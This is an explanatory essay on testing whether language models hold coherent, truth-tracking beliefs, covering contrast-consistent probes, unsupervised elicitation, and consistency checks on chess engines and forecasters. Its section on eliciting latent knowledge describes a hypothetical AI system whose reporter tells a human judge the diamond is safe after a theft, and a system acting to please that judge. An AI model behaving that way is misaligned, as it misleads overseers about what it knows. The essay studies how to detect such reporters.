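As a more realistic distraction, the researchers inserted a random opinion from a character called Alice into each text ("Alice thinks it is positive"). All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and became clear only when the text repeated her opinion several times. The probes may not have detected Alice's opinion as such. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the last word of the text matches the word Alice used.

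That explanation doesn't work for their third experiment, in which Alice gives no opinion on the text being tested. The prompt shows her naming the topics of other texts correctly, except that she always gives the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers for these texts but did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means, which don't use CCS's consistency loss, mostly gave the right answers.

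These distractions are artificial, but later work found the same problem in more natural data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used public statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning, and the prompt specified one or the other. Most methods, including those that use prompts rather than probes, found political leaning even when the prompt specified correctness. On comments from a news site, they tended to find toxicity whatever the prompt specified. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, only partly helped.

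So training usually finds the most prominent feature, which may not be truth even when truth is easy to read. On one topic-classification test with the 11-billion-parameter model T5, logistic regression trained with labels solved the task, while CCS, PCA and k-means stayed near chance.

### The contrast pairs do much of the work

Even if CCS often finds the wrong feature, it did well in the original experiments. Farquhar and colleagues cite the researcher Scott Emmons, who attributes most of that success to the contrast pairs and little to the consistency term. In Burns and colleagues' own results, PCA on the same pairs averaged 69.2 per cent accuracy, only two percentage points below CCS. CCS also has an adjustable constant that PCA lacks, so even that difference may not come from consistency.

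It makes sense that the pairs help so much, because the two texts in a pair have the same subject, style and length. Subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the network represents about those features, and centring then removes the average effect of the words "Yes" and "No". The remaining difference depends on how the answer fits the question, and an obvious possibility is that it reflects whether the answer is true.

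Farquhar and colleagues support Emmons's claim by measuring how often CCS and PCA give the same answer. Two methods that are each 70 per cent accurate and make independent errors would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of questions. In every combination of model and dataset, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. That threshold is easy to exceed, since any two methods that read the same activations are likely to fail on the same hard questions.

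PCA also doesn't ignore consistency as completely as they suggest. Let s₊ and s₋ be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. After centring, PCA looks for the direction with the largest average value of

(s₊ − s₋)² = s₊² + s₋² − 2s₊s₋

The first two terms reward scores far from zero, much as the second term of the CCS loss does. The last term rewards scores with opposite signs, a rough form of the negation rule. The similar results show that this rough form is enough, given the pairs. They also suggest that a more exact version would add little, and that any substantial gain has to come from other rules.

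### What the other rules add

To see how much the other rules could add, take three logically independent claims, A, B and C. They allow eight possible worlds. We can identify any proposition built from the claims with "and", "or" and "not" by the set of worlds in which it is true. There are 2⁸ = 256 such sets, so there are 256 distinct propositions, which form 128 pairs of a proposition and its negation.

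Under the negation rule alone, we can choose freely which member of each pair to label true, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible labellings. If the labels must also respect "and" and "or", the labels of A, B and C determine all the others, which leaves 2³ = 8 labellings, one for each possible world.

The same reasoning applies to credences. Under negation alone, we can choose one credence freely in each pair, which gives 128 free numbers. Full coherence requires all the credences to come from the probabilities of the eight worlds, which sum to one, so only seven numbers are free. If we know that some of the base claims imply or exclude others, some worlds are impossible and fewer than seven numbers are free.

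| Known relation between A, B and C | Worlds | Labellings under negation | Labellings under all rules | Free credences under negation | Free credences under all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2¹²⁸ | 8 | 128 | 7 |
| A implies B | 6 | 2³² | 6 | 32 | 5 |
| A implies B, and B implies C | 4 | 2⁸ | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Exactly one is true | 3 | 2⁴ | 3 | 4 | 2 |

These reductions are less useful than they look, because nearly all of them concern compound claims. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 1,000 independent yes-or-no questions, and the Boolean rules, including the negation rule, permit all of them. This is because any combination of answers extends to a coherent labelling of the questions' negations, conjunctions and disjunctions. Only known relations between the questions themselves, such as the implications in the table, rule out any of these combinations.

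The Boolean rules test whether the feature combines as truth does. The random words fail this test. If the researcher also adds "Banana" or "Shed" at random to conjunctions, the label of "A and B" will match what the labels of A and B imply only half the time. The chance that 20 conjunctions all match is about one in a million. Once the loss includes conjunctions, the theorem about arbitrary features therefore holds only for the simple claims from which the researcher builds them.

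### Which side is true?

Implication can also settle which end of the probe's scale means "true". The earlier example of a CCS probe with its two sides swapped passed every negation check but failed on a conjunction, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose p is a coherent set of credences and a probe returns q = 1 − p for every claim. Its credences in a claim and its negation still sum to one:

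q(A) + q(not A) = 2 − (p(A) + p(not A)) = 1

But "A and B" implies A, so p(A and B) ≤ p(A). Subtracting both sides from 1 reverses the inequality:

q(A and B) ≥ q(A)

The reversed probe gives a conjunction at least as much credence as each of its parts. The rule allows at most as much, so the probe can pass only where the credences are equal.

Any implication between two claims with clearly different credences can reveal reversed probabilities. Zhu and colleagues extracted reversed probabilities for dice at some layers. Comparing "The die will show a 5" with "The die will show an odd number" would have been enough to expose those layers, because the first claim implies the second and is less likely.

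Coherence tests detect a probe that reverses its credences, but not one that is consistently wrong about the facts. If a probe reverses its credences in every claim about companies, including the compound ones, it will fail on implications between those claims. But a probe that is wrong about each basic fact about companies will pass every coherence test if its credences in compound claims follow from those mistakes.

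### What survives every logical rule

Each of the eight worlds in the earlier example gives a coherent labelling, and logic gives no reason to prefer the actual one. This is Levinstein and Herrmann's core argument, made in 2023, against finding beliefs by coherence alone. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with three properties a probe might track: whether a statement is true in some other possible world, whether most Westerners believe it, and whether it is both true and easy to verify. The last two would also pass an accuracy test on settled facts.

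Only truth in another possible world is certain to satisfy every rule. "True and easy to verify" breaks the negation rule on open questions, since neither "The number of stars is even" nor "The number of stars is odd" is easy to verify. Majority belief can break the conjunction rule. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Two of the three believe A and two believe B, but only one believes "A and B". A probe that returned 1 for majority beliefs and 0 for everything else would return 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for "A and B", although the rule requires 1 for the conjunction.

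The share of people who believe each claim is harder to rule out. In the example, the shares are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are coherent. The shares are always coherent if each person has a consistent opinion on every claim, because they are then a weighted average of valuations, and the coherent set is exactly the set of such averages.

| Feature | Negation | All logical rules | Accurate on settled facts |
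|---|---|---|---|
| A random word in each text | Passes | Fails | No |
| Truth with the scale reversed | Passes | Fails | No |
| True and easy to verify | Fails on open questions | Fails | Yes |
| Belief by a majority | Passes unless there is a tie | Can fail | Mostly |
| Beliefs of a consistent conspiracy theorist | Passes | Passes | No |
| Conclusions of a careful, consistent judge | Passes | Passes | Yes |

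The careful judge in the last row poses the hardest problem, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu described in the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault while a human judge watches through a camera. Researchers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about the vault from the system's internal state. They train it on cases where people know the right answer.

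Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator reports what the system has worked out, while the human simulator reports what the judge would conclude from the camera images. Their reports differ only when the judge is wrong. If a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

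A coherence check can't distinguish them. The human simulator might give 0.99 to "The diamond is in the vault", 0.01 to its negation and 0.97 to "The diamond is in the vault and the door is locked". These credences are coherent because a careful judge's beliefs about the vault are coherent. A simulator that copied the logical mistakes real people make would fail some checks, but one that simulated a careful judge would pass them.

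Burns replies, in the companion post to the CCS paper, that a network probably has only a few truth-like features. If so, researchers could list them all and use further constraints to find the one that represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are few, because representing what different political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions think helps a model predict text on the internet.

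The number of such features may matter less than this dispute suggests. In the best case, each question with a known answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, so ten questions could reduce about a thousand viewpoints to one. These questions cannot eliminate the human simulator, because people know the answers to all of them. Burns's reply therefore depends on finding a constraint that separates the model's knowledge from human judgment without an answer key. Even without one, a list of candidates would be useful, because if two coherent probes disagreed about the diamond, we would at least know to check the camera.

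### Does it help that probes are linear?

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a real probe may be unable to express the arbitrary features in their theorems. For example, a linear probe can't detect whether a question has an even number of letters unless the network already represents this.

On a small training set, though, linearity excludes very little. Suppose each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,096 weights, and the training set has 2,000 contrast pairs, which require only 4,000 outputs. Unless the activations are related in some special way, some choice of weights will fit almost any set of answers to these pairs. (Centring does exclude giving every question the same answer.) But memorised answers won't carry over to new pairs, so testing on new pairs should leave features that the network itself represents along a direction.

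Such features can still be surprising. "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so a direction that only detected the word would give both texts the same score. To satisfy the negation rule, the probe must give "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed" a high score, and the other two combinations a low score. The CCS probes that reached 100 per cent accuracy therefore relied on a direction for the combination of the two words, although that combination has no obvious use.

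Linearity helps more when the check includes compound claims. A linear probe reads the activation for "A and B" without access to its own credences in A and B, so it can't calculate its credence in the compound from those two. It can pass only if the network has combined the two claims and represents the result along the same direction. This would exclude many accidental features, but not the beliefs of a character or a judge, because a network that predicts what people write often has to work out what they would think of a compound claim.

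### Searching for coherence across many claims

If richer rules exclude more features, we could use them to find a probe as well as to test one. Hess and Levine propose keeping the two parts of the CCS loss, incoherence and indecisiveness, but training probes on many related claims at once. Incoherence would then measure how far the credences, taken together, are from the coherent set. The claims could include conjunctions and disjunctions, each in several wordings, and the loss could cover probes at several layers. They suggest using several probes because a model's beliefs may arise from many internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. If probes that read different rules of thumb agree with each other and with the laws of probability, it makes more sense to say that the model has a belief.

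Including conjunctions would settle which side of the probe means "true", but the loss would still need its second part, which penalises indecisiveness. Suppose a probe gives 0.5 to every simple claim and its negation, 0.25 to every "A and B" and 0.75 to every "A or B". For independent claims, these credences are coherent, since they correspond to equal probabilities for all possible worlds. Yet they depend only on the connectives. One measure of indecisiveness that Hess and Levine suggest is the largest entropy, or average uncertainty, of any distribution that fits the credences. Using it in the loss would penalise this probe heavily, but it would also penalise justified uncertainty about open questions. In addition, any rule included in the loss can no longer be used as a held-out test.

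Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for coherent labels instead of a coherent probe. It labels a set of claims true or false without any answer key, and the researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels. The search tries to maximise

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

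where α sets the balance between the two parts. To measure mutual predictability, the researchers show the model all the other claims with their labels and record the probability it gives to the label of the remaining one. They do this for every claim and add up the logarithms. The score is high if the labels all seem to follow from a single concept that the model already has.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims of the form "X is more harmless than Y". Two compare lying with honesty, once in each order, and the other two do the same for cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Logic requires opposite labels within each pair, which allows four labellings. Two of these don't fit a single concept, because one favours honesty and cheating, and the other favours lying and correct code. The remaining two each fit a single concept, but the one that calls lying and cheating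 "more harmless" conflicts with what the model has learned about the word, so in this example the model's knowledge of language, rather than logic, determines which of the two is true.

The search starts with about eight random labels and adds more one at a time. After each addition it repairs any contradictions, for example when two different answers to a sum are both labelled true. It keeps the new labels if the score rises and occasionally if the score falls, which helps it escape poor early choices. The table compares the accuracy of models trained on ICM's labels with that of CCS probes and of models trained on external labels.

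| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (labels from people) |

The CCS figures are for the best layer and the better of the two directions, choices that require known answers. ICM still scored 10 to 28 points higher. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because CCS trains a linear probe and ICM fine-tunes a whole model.

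When Wen and colleagues removed logical consistency, accuracy on the misconceptions fell only moderately. It was essential on the comparisons of replies, because without it the search almost always gave every claim the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability matters most and that logical consistency mainly prevents this failure. They also suggest that mutual predictability may enforce more complicated probabilistic relations that nobody has written down as rules.

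The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and similar methods as ways of finding the answers that are jointly most likely according to the pretrained model. It calls this joint likelihood "coherence", which is different from obeying the laws of probability. Its main theorem is that such methods succeed when the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that generated the data. On this account, the search can bring out what the model has already learned, but the quality of the labels is limited by the quality of the model's predictions.

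Wen and colleagues demonstrate the limit by pairing poems so that one in each pair mentioned the sun, and defining that one as better. Nothing in the model's concept of a good poem corresponds to this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. Methods can also fail when a concept is too prominent. Instead of ICM, Canavan and colleagues tested a method that takes less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous answers. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's, but it was also unreliable when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth.

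One test of ICM bears on whether it finds what people would say or what is true. In that test, which asked which of two blog posts a man had written, five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time, while ICM reached 80 per cent, about the same as training on correct labels. So ICM did not simply reproduce human guesses. But people have no strong shared opinion about who wrote a given post, so there was no confident human error for ICM to copy. The test on common misconceptions comes closer to having such an error, although people have written a great deal about why these beliefs are wrong. Neither test resembles the vault, where every judge is confident and mistaken.

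### What else a belief would need

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence has to work together with their three other criteria: accuracy, uniformity and use. Each of the four excludes some features that the others allow.

Accuracy means being right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs. Similarly, when we interpret a stranger who speaks an unknown language, we start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assume that she is mostly right about them. Requiring accuracy rules out credences that are consistent but wrong, like those of a consistent conspiracy theorist, and shows which side of the probe means "true".

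Coherence in turn excludes features that are accurate only on a narrow set of sentences. In Levinstein and Herrmann's test with negated sentences, for example, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. Besides obeying the rules, the representation must be rich, meaning that if it covers some claims, it also covers their logical combinations.

Uniformity requires the same method of reading the activations to work across subjects. If truth lay along one direction for cities and the opposite direction for animals, a researcher would need to know which direction applied before reading a claim about a new subject. Uniformity would justify using a probe trained on settled facts to read credences about open questions. The evidence so far is somewhat discouraging, since Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions even for affirmative and negated statements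 about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein would still accept a more complicated method, such as one that reads compound claims at later layers, if it worked across subjects.

None of these three criteria excludes the human simulator, because the judge is right about settled facts, has coherent beliefs and has opinions on every subject. The remaining criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief when producing its output.

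Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation as a belief by changing the representation. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to advise someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activation for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was probably using that activation as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein caution that no comprehensive test of this kind exists, because nobody understands the overall process by which a language model produces its output.

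Testing how the system uses a feature could separate the two reporters in the vault, but only with the right kind of task. A system that acts to please the judge also uses its representation of the judge's beliefs, for instance when it writes a reassuring message. Suppose researchers push the candidate feature towards "The diamond is gone". If only the message changes, the feature probably represents the judge's opinion. If the system also locks the exits, the feature is more likely to represent the system's own conclusion about the diamond.

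## Does coherence predict accuracy once the answers are known?

Nearly all the evidence comes from models' outputs, such as a forecast in a written answer or a chess program's rating of a position. It carries over to probes only if a probe's credences become incoherent for the same reason as a model's answers. When a model has a poor grasp of a question, its answers to different versions of the question tend to conflict and to be wrong. But a probe that adds a fixed amount to the score of every claim containing "not" is incoherent for a different reason, and the size of its violations doesn't show how well it tracks truth. The probe must also track truth to begin with. One small comparison on probes is discouraging, since the most coherent layer in Zhu and colleagues' dice study gave reversed probabilities.

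### A superhuman chess program's mistakes

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, explain that a coherence check needs a relation between inputs that implies a relation between the true answers. For example, winning the World Cup implies getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of getting through the group stage has made at least one faulty forecast.

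Chess suits this kind of test because the best programs play far better than any human. We can easily measure their overall strength from the games they win, but people can't reliably judge whether a program has rated a single difficult position correctly. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They made four kinds of change to positions that should leave the rating the same, after allowing for whose turn it is. The table gives the percentage of positions in which the rating changed by more than each amount.

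| Change | Why the rating should stay the same | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | Direction matters only for pawns and castling, which these positions lack | 20.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Play Leela's recommended move | The rating already assumes the best play | 19.5 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Play the only legal move | The player has no choice | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | < 0.01 |
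| Swap White's and Black's positions | Each side takes over the other's situation | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | < 0.01 | 0 |

The first row covers 200,000 randomly generated positions, and each of the others covers 400,000 positions from master games. Most ratings hardly changed, but turning the board moved the rating by more than a quarter of the whole scale in 0.09 per cent of the random positions, or about 180 of them.

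In one position from a master game, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put the chance at zero, because the move allowed White to checkmate. Even an amateur who couldn't rate the position can see that at least one of the two ratings must be badly wrong. So a system can be plainly wrong about a single case even if it is far better than any human overall.

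Leela became more coherent as more search made it stronger. The results above are for 400 steps of search through possible continuations per position. With 3,200 steps, the recommended move changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 6.5 per cent of positions, down from 19.5 per cent, and by more than 0.25 in 0.03 per cent, down from 0.2 per cent.

Coherence tracks accuracy less closely across different programs. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of another program, Stockfish, after adjusting both to play about as well as Leela. One version rates positions with a neural network. The other uses rules written by chess experts and makes up for their weakness by searching about fifty times as many positions. Playing the recommended move changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 5.1 per cent of positions for the neural version and 1.6 per cent for the rule-based one, so judging them by coherence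 would wrongly suggest that the rule-based version was the better player.

The number of failures found also depends on how the tester searches. To find severe failures, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that starts with 1,000 random positions, keeps those whose rating changes most when the board is rotated 180 degrees, and produces new positions by exchanging and moving pieces. Among 50,000 positions, it found rating changes above 0.75 in 0.09 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent in a random search. Two more runs of the algorithm found them in 0.2 and 0.08 per cent. The algorithm found fewer small changes than the random search, with about 9 per cent of positions above 0.05 instead of 15. Testers who see a low failure rate on random examples may therefore miss serious errors that a targeted search would find.

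### Early tests on forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues then tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on forecasts of events up to decades ahead. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | Example | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo (per cent) | Strong violations, GPT-4 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will women hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035, or half or fewer? | 52.6 | 10.9 |
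| Paraphrase | The same question in four wordings | 30.8 | 12.5 |
| Monotonicity | The men's 100-metre record in 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040 can't get slower | 42.0 | 16.0 |
| Bayes' rule | p(A given B) × p(B) = p(B given A) × p(A) | 68.6 | 58.8 |

The results for Bayes' rule look much worse than the others partly because of the scoring. A score above 0.2 counts as a strong violation. The score for negation is the raw gap, but the score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap above 0.04 is enough. Randomness in the answers explains only a small part of the incoherence. When the researchers asked the same question four times instead of paraphrasing it, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations.

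They also tried to make GPT-4 more coherent by telling it to write down the opposite question and answer both. Strong violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent for negation, but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent for paraphrases and from 58.8 to 68.6 per cent for Bayes' rule. Each increase amounts to only about five sets of questions and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the improvement on negation spread to the other rules.

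In the legal tests, one model predicted whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact reversed the model's prediction only when that prediction was close to 50 per cent. Rewording the fact the model attended to most reversed half of its predictions of "no violation" and 7 per cent of its predictions of "violation". Targeted search found many more inconsistencies than random testing, as it did in chess.

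Fluri and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-turbo decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on real criminal records and on versions edited to be better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same person with a worse record. They attribute this fairly low rate of 5 per cent to the simplicity of the records, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule consistently, though such a rule need not be legally correct.

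None of these tests could show whether the more coherent forecaster or judge was more accurate, because the forecasts were about events that hadn't happened yet and experts can disagree about the right legal decision.

### Forecasts whose answers arrived

Paleka and colleagues could compare coherence with accuracy because their questions resolved soon after the models' training data ended. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated another 1,000 from news articles, all resolving between May and August 2024. GPT-4o wrote the related questions and rejected sets that lacked the intended logical form. It also scored pairs of questions for relevance, to avoid conditional questions about unrelated subjects, such as SpaceX's value given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

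The study had 15 forecasters, built from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most models appeared twice, once answering directly and once after writing out their reasoning. Paleka and colleagues left out any forecaster with a Brier score above 0.25, which is the score for answering 0.5 every time. They measured how well each forecaster's average violation predicted its Brier score. The correlations in the table use the arbitrage metric for violations, which is the profit that a trader could guarantee. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

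| Rule | Does a constant 0.5 pass? | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Disjunction | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B and not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
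| Product rule | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Total probability | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | No | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product rules predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions, possibly because a forecaster can't satisfy them by staying close to 0.5, as it can with negation. If some forecasters stayed close to 0.5, they would have had small negation violations but poor Brier scores, which could explain the negative correlation on the news questions. On those questions, the three rules that a forecaster would break by always answering 0.5 had the highest correlations.

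The results also depend on the measure. With the alternative measure based on sampling possible worlds, the correlation for total probability on the forecasting sites was 0.77 instead of 0.20. The correlations for all ten rules combined were 0.85 and 0.66 with this measure.

The individual correlations are very uncertain because there are so few forecasters. Even with 15 independent forecasters, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.85 for a correlation of 0.60, and from about −0.74 to 0.19 for a correlation of −0.36. The real uncertainty is greater, because many of the forecasters share a model and the researchers excluded some of them. Two measures, ten rules and two sets of questions give 40 correlations, so we should expect the highest to exaggerate the true relationship. The product rules did well on both sets, which is better evidence than the 0.92 alone.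 Paleka and colleagues cite an earlier study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between coherence on paraphrases and accuracy on questions about common misconceptions.

Another problem is that more capable models may be both more coherent and more accurate. To see how much general ability could explain, Paleka and colleagues compared each model's Brier score with its error rate on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The two correlated at 0.55 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.38 on those from the news. The ten rules combined predicted the Brier score only slightly better than the exam did, but the product rule predicted it much better.

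The fact that ability explains both coherence and accuracy doesn't matter for choosing a forecaster, but it does matter for probes. A researcher who compares several probes on the same network holds the network's ability constant, so ability can't explain why a more coherent probe is more accurate. A correlation would have to come from differences in how well the probes read what the network represents.

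### Making a forecaster more coherent

If incoherence causes errors, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a procedure that corrects a model's forecasts, in this case GPT-4o-mini's. It generates questions related to the original one, asks the model each question separately, moves the forecasts to nearby coherent values and returns the corrected forecast for the original question.

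The corrected forecasts can still be incoherent. If the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, ArbitrageForecaster averages the first two to answer the original question and the last two to answer the paraphrase. Its answers still differ, at about 0.55 and 0.65. Repeating the procedure on its own output reduces the conflict. The table gives the average violations and the Brier score on the news questions after four rounds.

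| Corrected for | Negation | Paraphrase | Product rule | Average of ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

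Correcting for negation reduced negation violations to about a ninth of their previous level, but it doubled violations of the product rule and made the forecasts less accurate. This doesn't contradict the theorem that the nearest coherent credences score better, because it applies to the total score for all the questions in a set, while the Brier scores in the table count only the original question.

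For example, suppose the model gives 0.9 to a question and 0.6 to its negation, which implies 0.4 for the question. The correction moves the answer to about 0.71. If the answer turns out to be yes, the logarithmic penalty for the negated question falls from 0.92 to 0.34, but the penalty for the original question rises from 0.11 to 0.34. The total is lower, yet the forecast we wanted has become worse. This will happen often if a model answers negated questions less well than ordinary ones. Fluri and colleagues saw GPT-3.5-turbo misread negated questions in just this way, sometimes giving the probability of the opposite event. (The guarantee for this correction also applies to the logarithmic penalty, not to the squared error in the Brier score.)

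Correcting for paraphrases or total probability did improve accuracy slightly, and correcting for total probability also reduced the average violation of all ten rules. But both corrections combine several forecasts relevant to the same event, and averaging noisy forecasts often improves accuracy whether or not it makes them coherent. Paleka and colleagues suggest a comparison that could settle this, with a model that considers the related questions before it answers. They conclude that the procedure doesn't reliably improve accuracy, or coherence on rules other than those it corrects. They didn't correct for all ten rules at once because one round would take 49 calls to the model per question, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o-mini.

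Some evidence suggests that improving a model's accuracy can also make it more coherent. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts. The model then had fewer arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' questions, although the training didn't target coherence. This fits the idea that knowing more about the world makes forecasts more coherent, but that fixing incoherence doesn't by itself add that knowledge.

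### Coherence as a training signal in 2026

Recent proposals treat coherence as one training signal among several. Andrews suggests using a bettor's guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. A researcher would first list possible outcomes, such as combinations of rain and sunshine in Boston and New York, and build every event from them. The logical relations between events would then be known by construction, and the penalty would cover all of them without labels. He also recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

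Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tried this kind of training on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. A "trader" looked for bets with a guaranteed profit, and the training penalised the model for the trader's gains. The profit available from negations fell by a factor of about a hundred. Without a term that rewarded calibration, half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers. With that term, the models became more coherent without losing accuracy on the task, but the training did nothing to stop them from making up facts. The 7-billion-parameter model had near-maximal confidence on most items, so Dragonevskiy doesn't count all of its low incoherence as an improvement.

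The same paper gives a reason why predicting text better need not make a model more coherent. Suppose half the writers in the training data affirm a claim and half deny it. Those who affirm it write formally 80 per cent of the time, and those who deny it 20 per cent of the time. A perfect predictor of this text will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A trader can buy a bet on the claim at 0.2 and sell the same bet at 0.8, for a guaranteed profit of 0.6. More data or a larger model won't remove this profit, because the predictor is already perfect.

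Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor is rational to treat style as evidence about the author, but argues that a user's choice of style is not evidence about the claim. So a model can predict text very well and still give incoherent answers when people phrase the same question differently.

### Total probability in frontier models

The models in the studies of 2023 and 2024 are now old, so their failure rates don't describe current systems. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the rule of total probability. In each item, the model has to infer a hidden fact from records. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and a source called the Gazette may be careful or careless. Separate prompts ask for the probability that the plant will close, the probability of each kind of source, and the probability of closure given each kind.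 The correct answers satisfy the rule:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Here 0.258 is the probability that the Gazette is careful, 0.114 is the probability of closure if it is careful, and the second product covers the case where it is careless. Potash built the items from known probabilities, so he could measure coherence and accuracy separately.

The gap is the difference, in log-odds, between the model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other credences. Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The error is the distance, on the same scale, between the direct answer and the correct one. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to estimate how much of the gap persists when the wording changes.

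| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Correlation of gap with error | Average error, gap up to 0.1 | Average error, gap above 0.5 (number of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) |
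| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) |

The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it is calculated from a subset of the questions and gives more weight to large gaps. Separating it from noise helps distinguish Gemini from GLM, which had equal average gaps. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps tended to persist, and asking again would not remove them.

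In every model, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth. This is the most direct evidence so far that incoherence can identify unreliable answers, but part of the relationship is arithmetic, as Potash points out. If the direct answer and the implied answer are 1 apart, their distances from the truth must add up to at least 1. The difficulty of the items probably explains another part. Direct answers had an average error of 0.09 on items that stated every probability and 0.69 on items that used words such as "usually", where the gaps were also larger. The correlations combine both kinds of item, so some of them may reflect only that vague items are harder.

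Some of the error on vague items comes from how a model translates "usually" into a number, which is not really a failure of reasoning. The correlations also use the gap for a single wording, so they don't show whether the persistent part of the gap predicts error better than the noise does.

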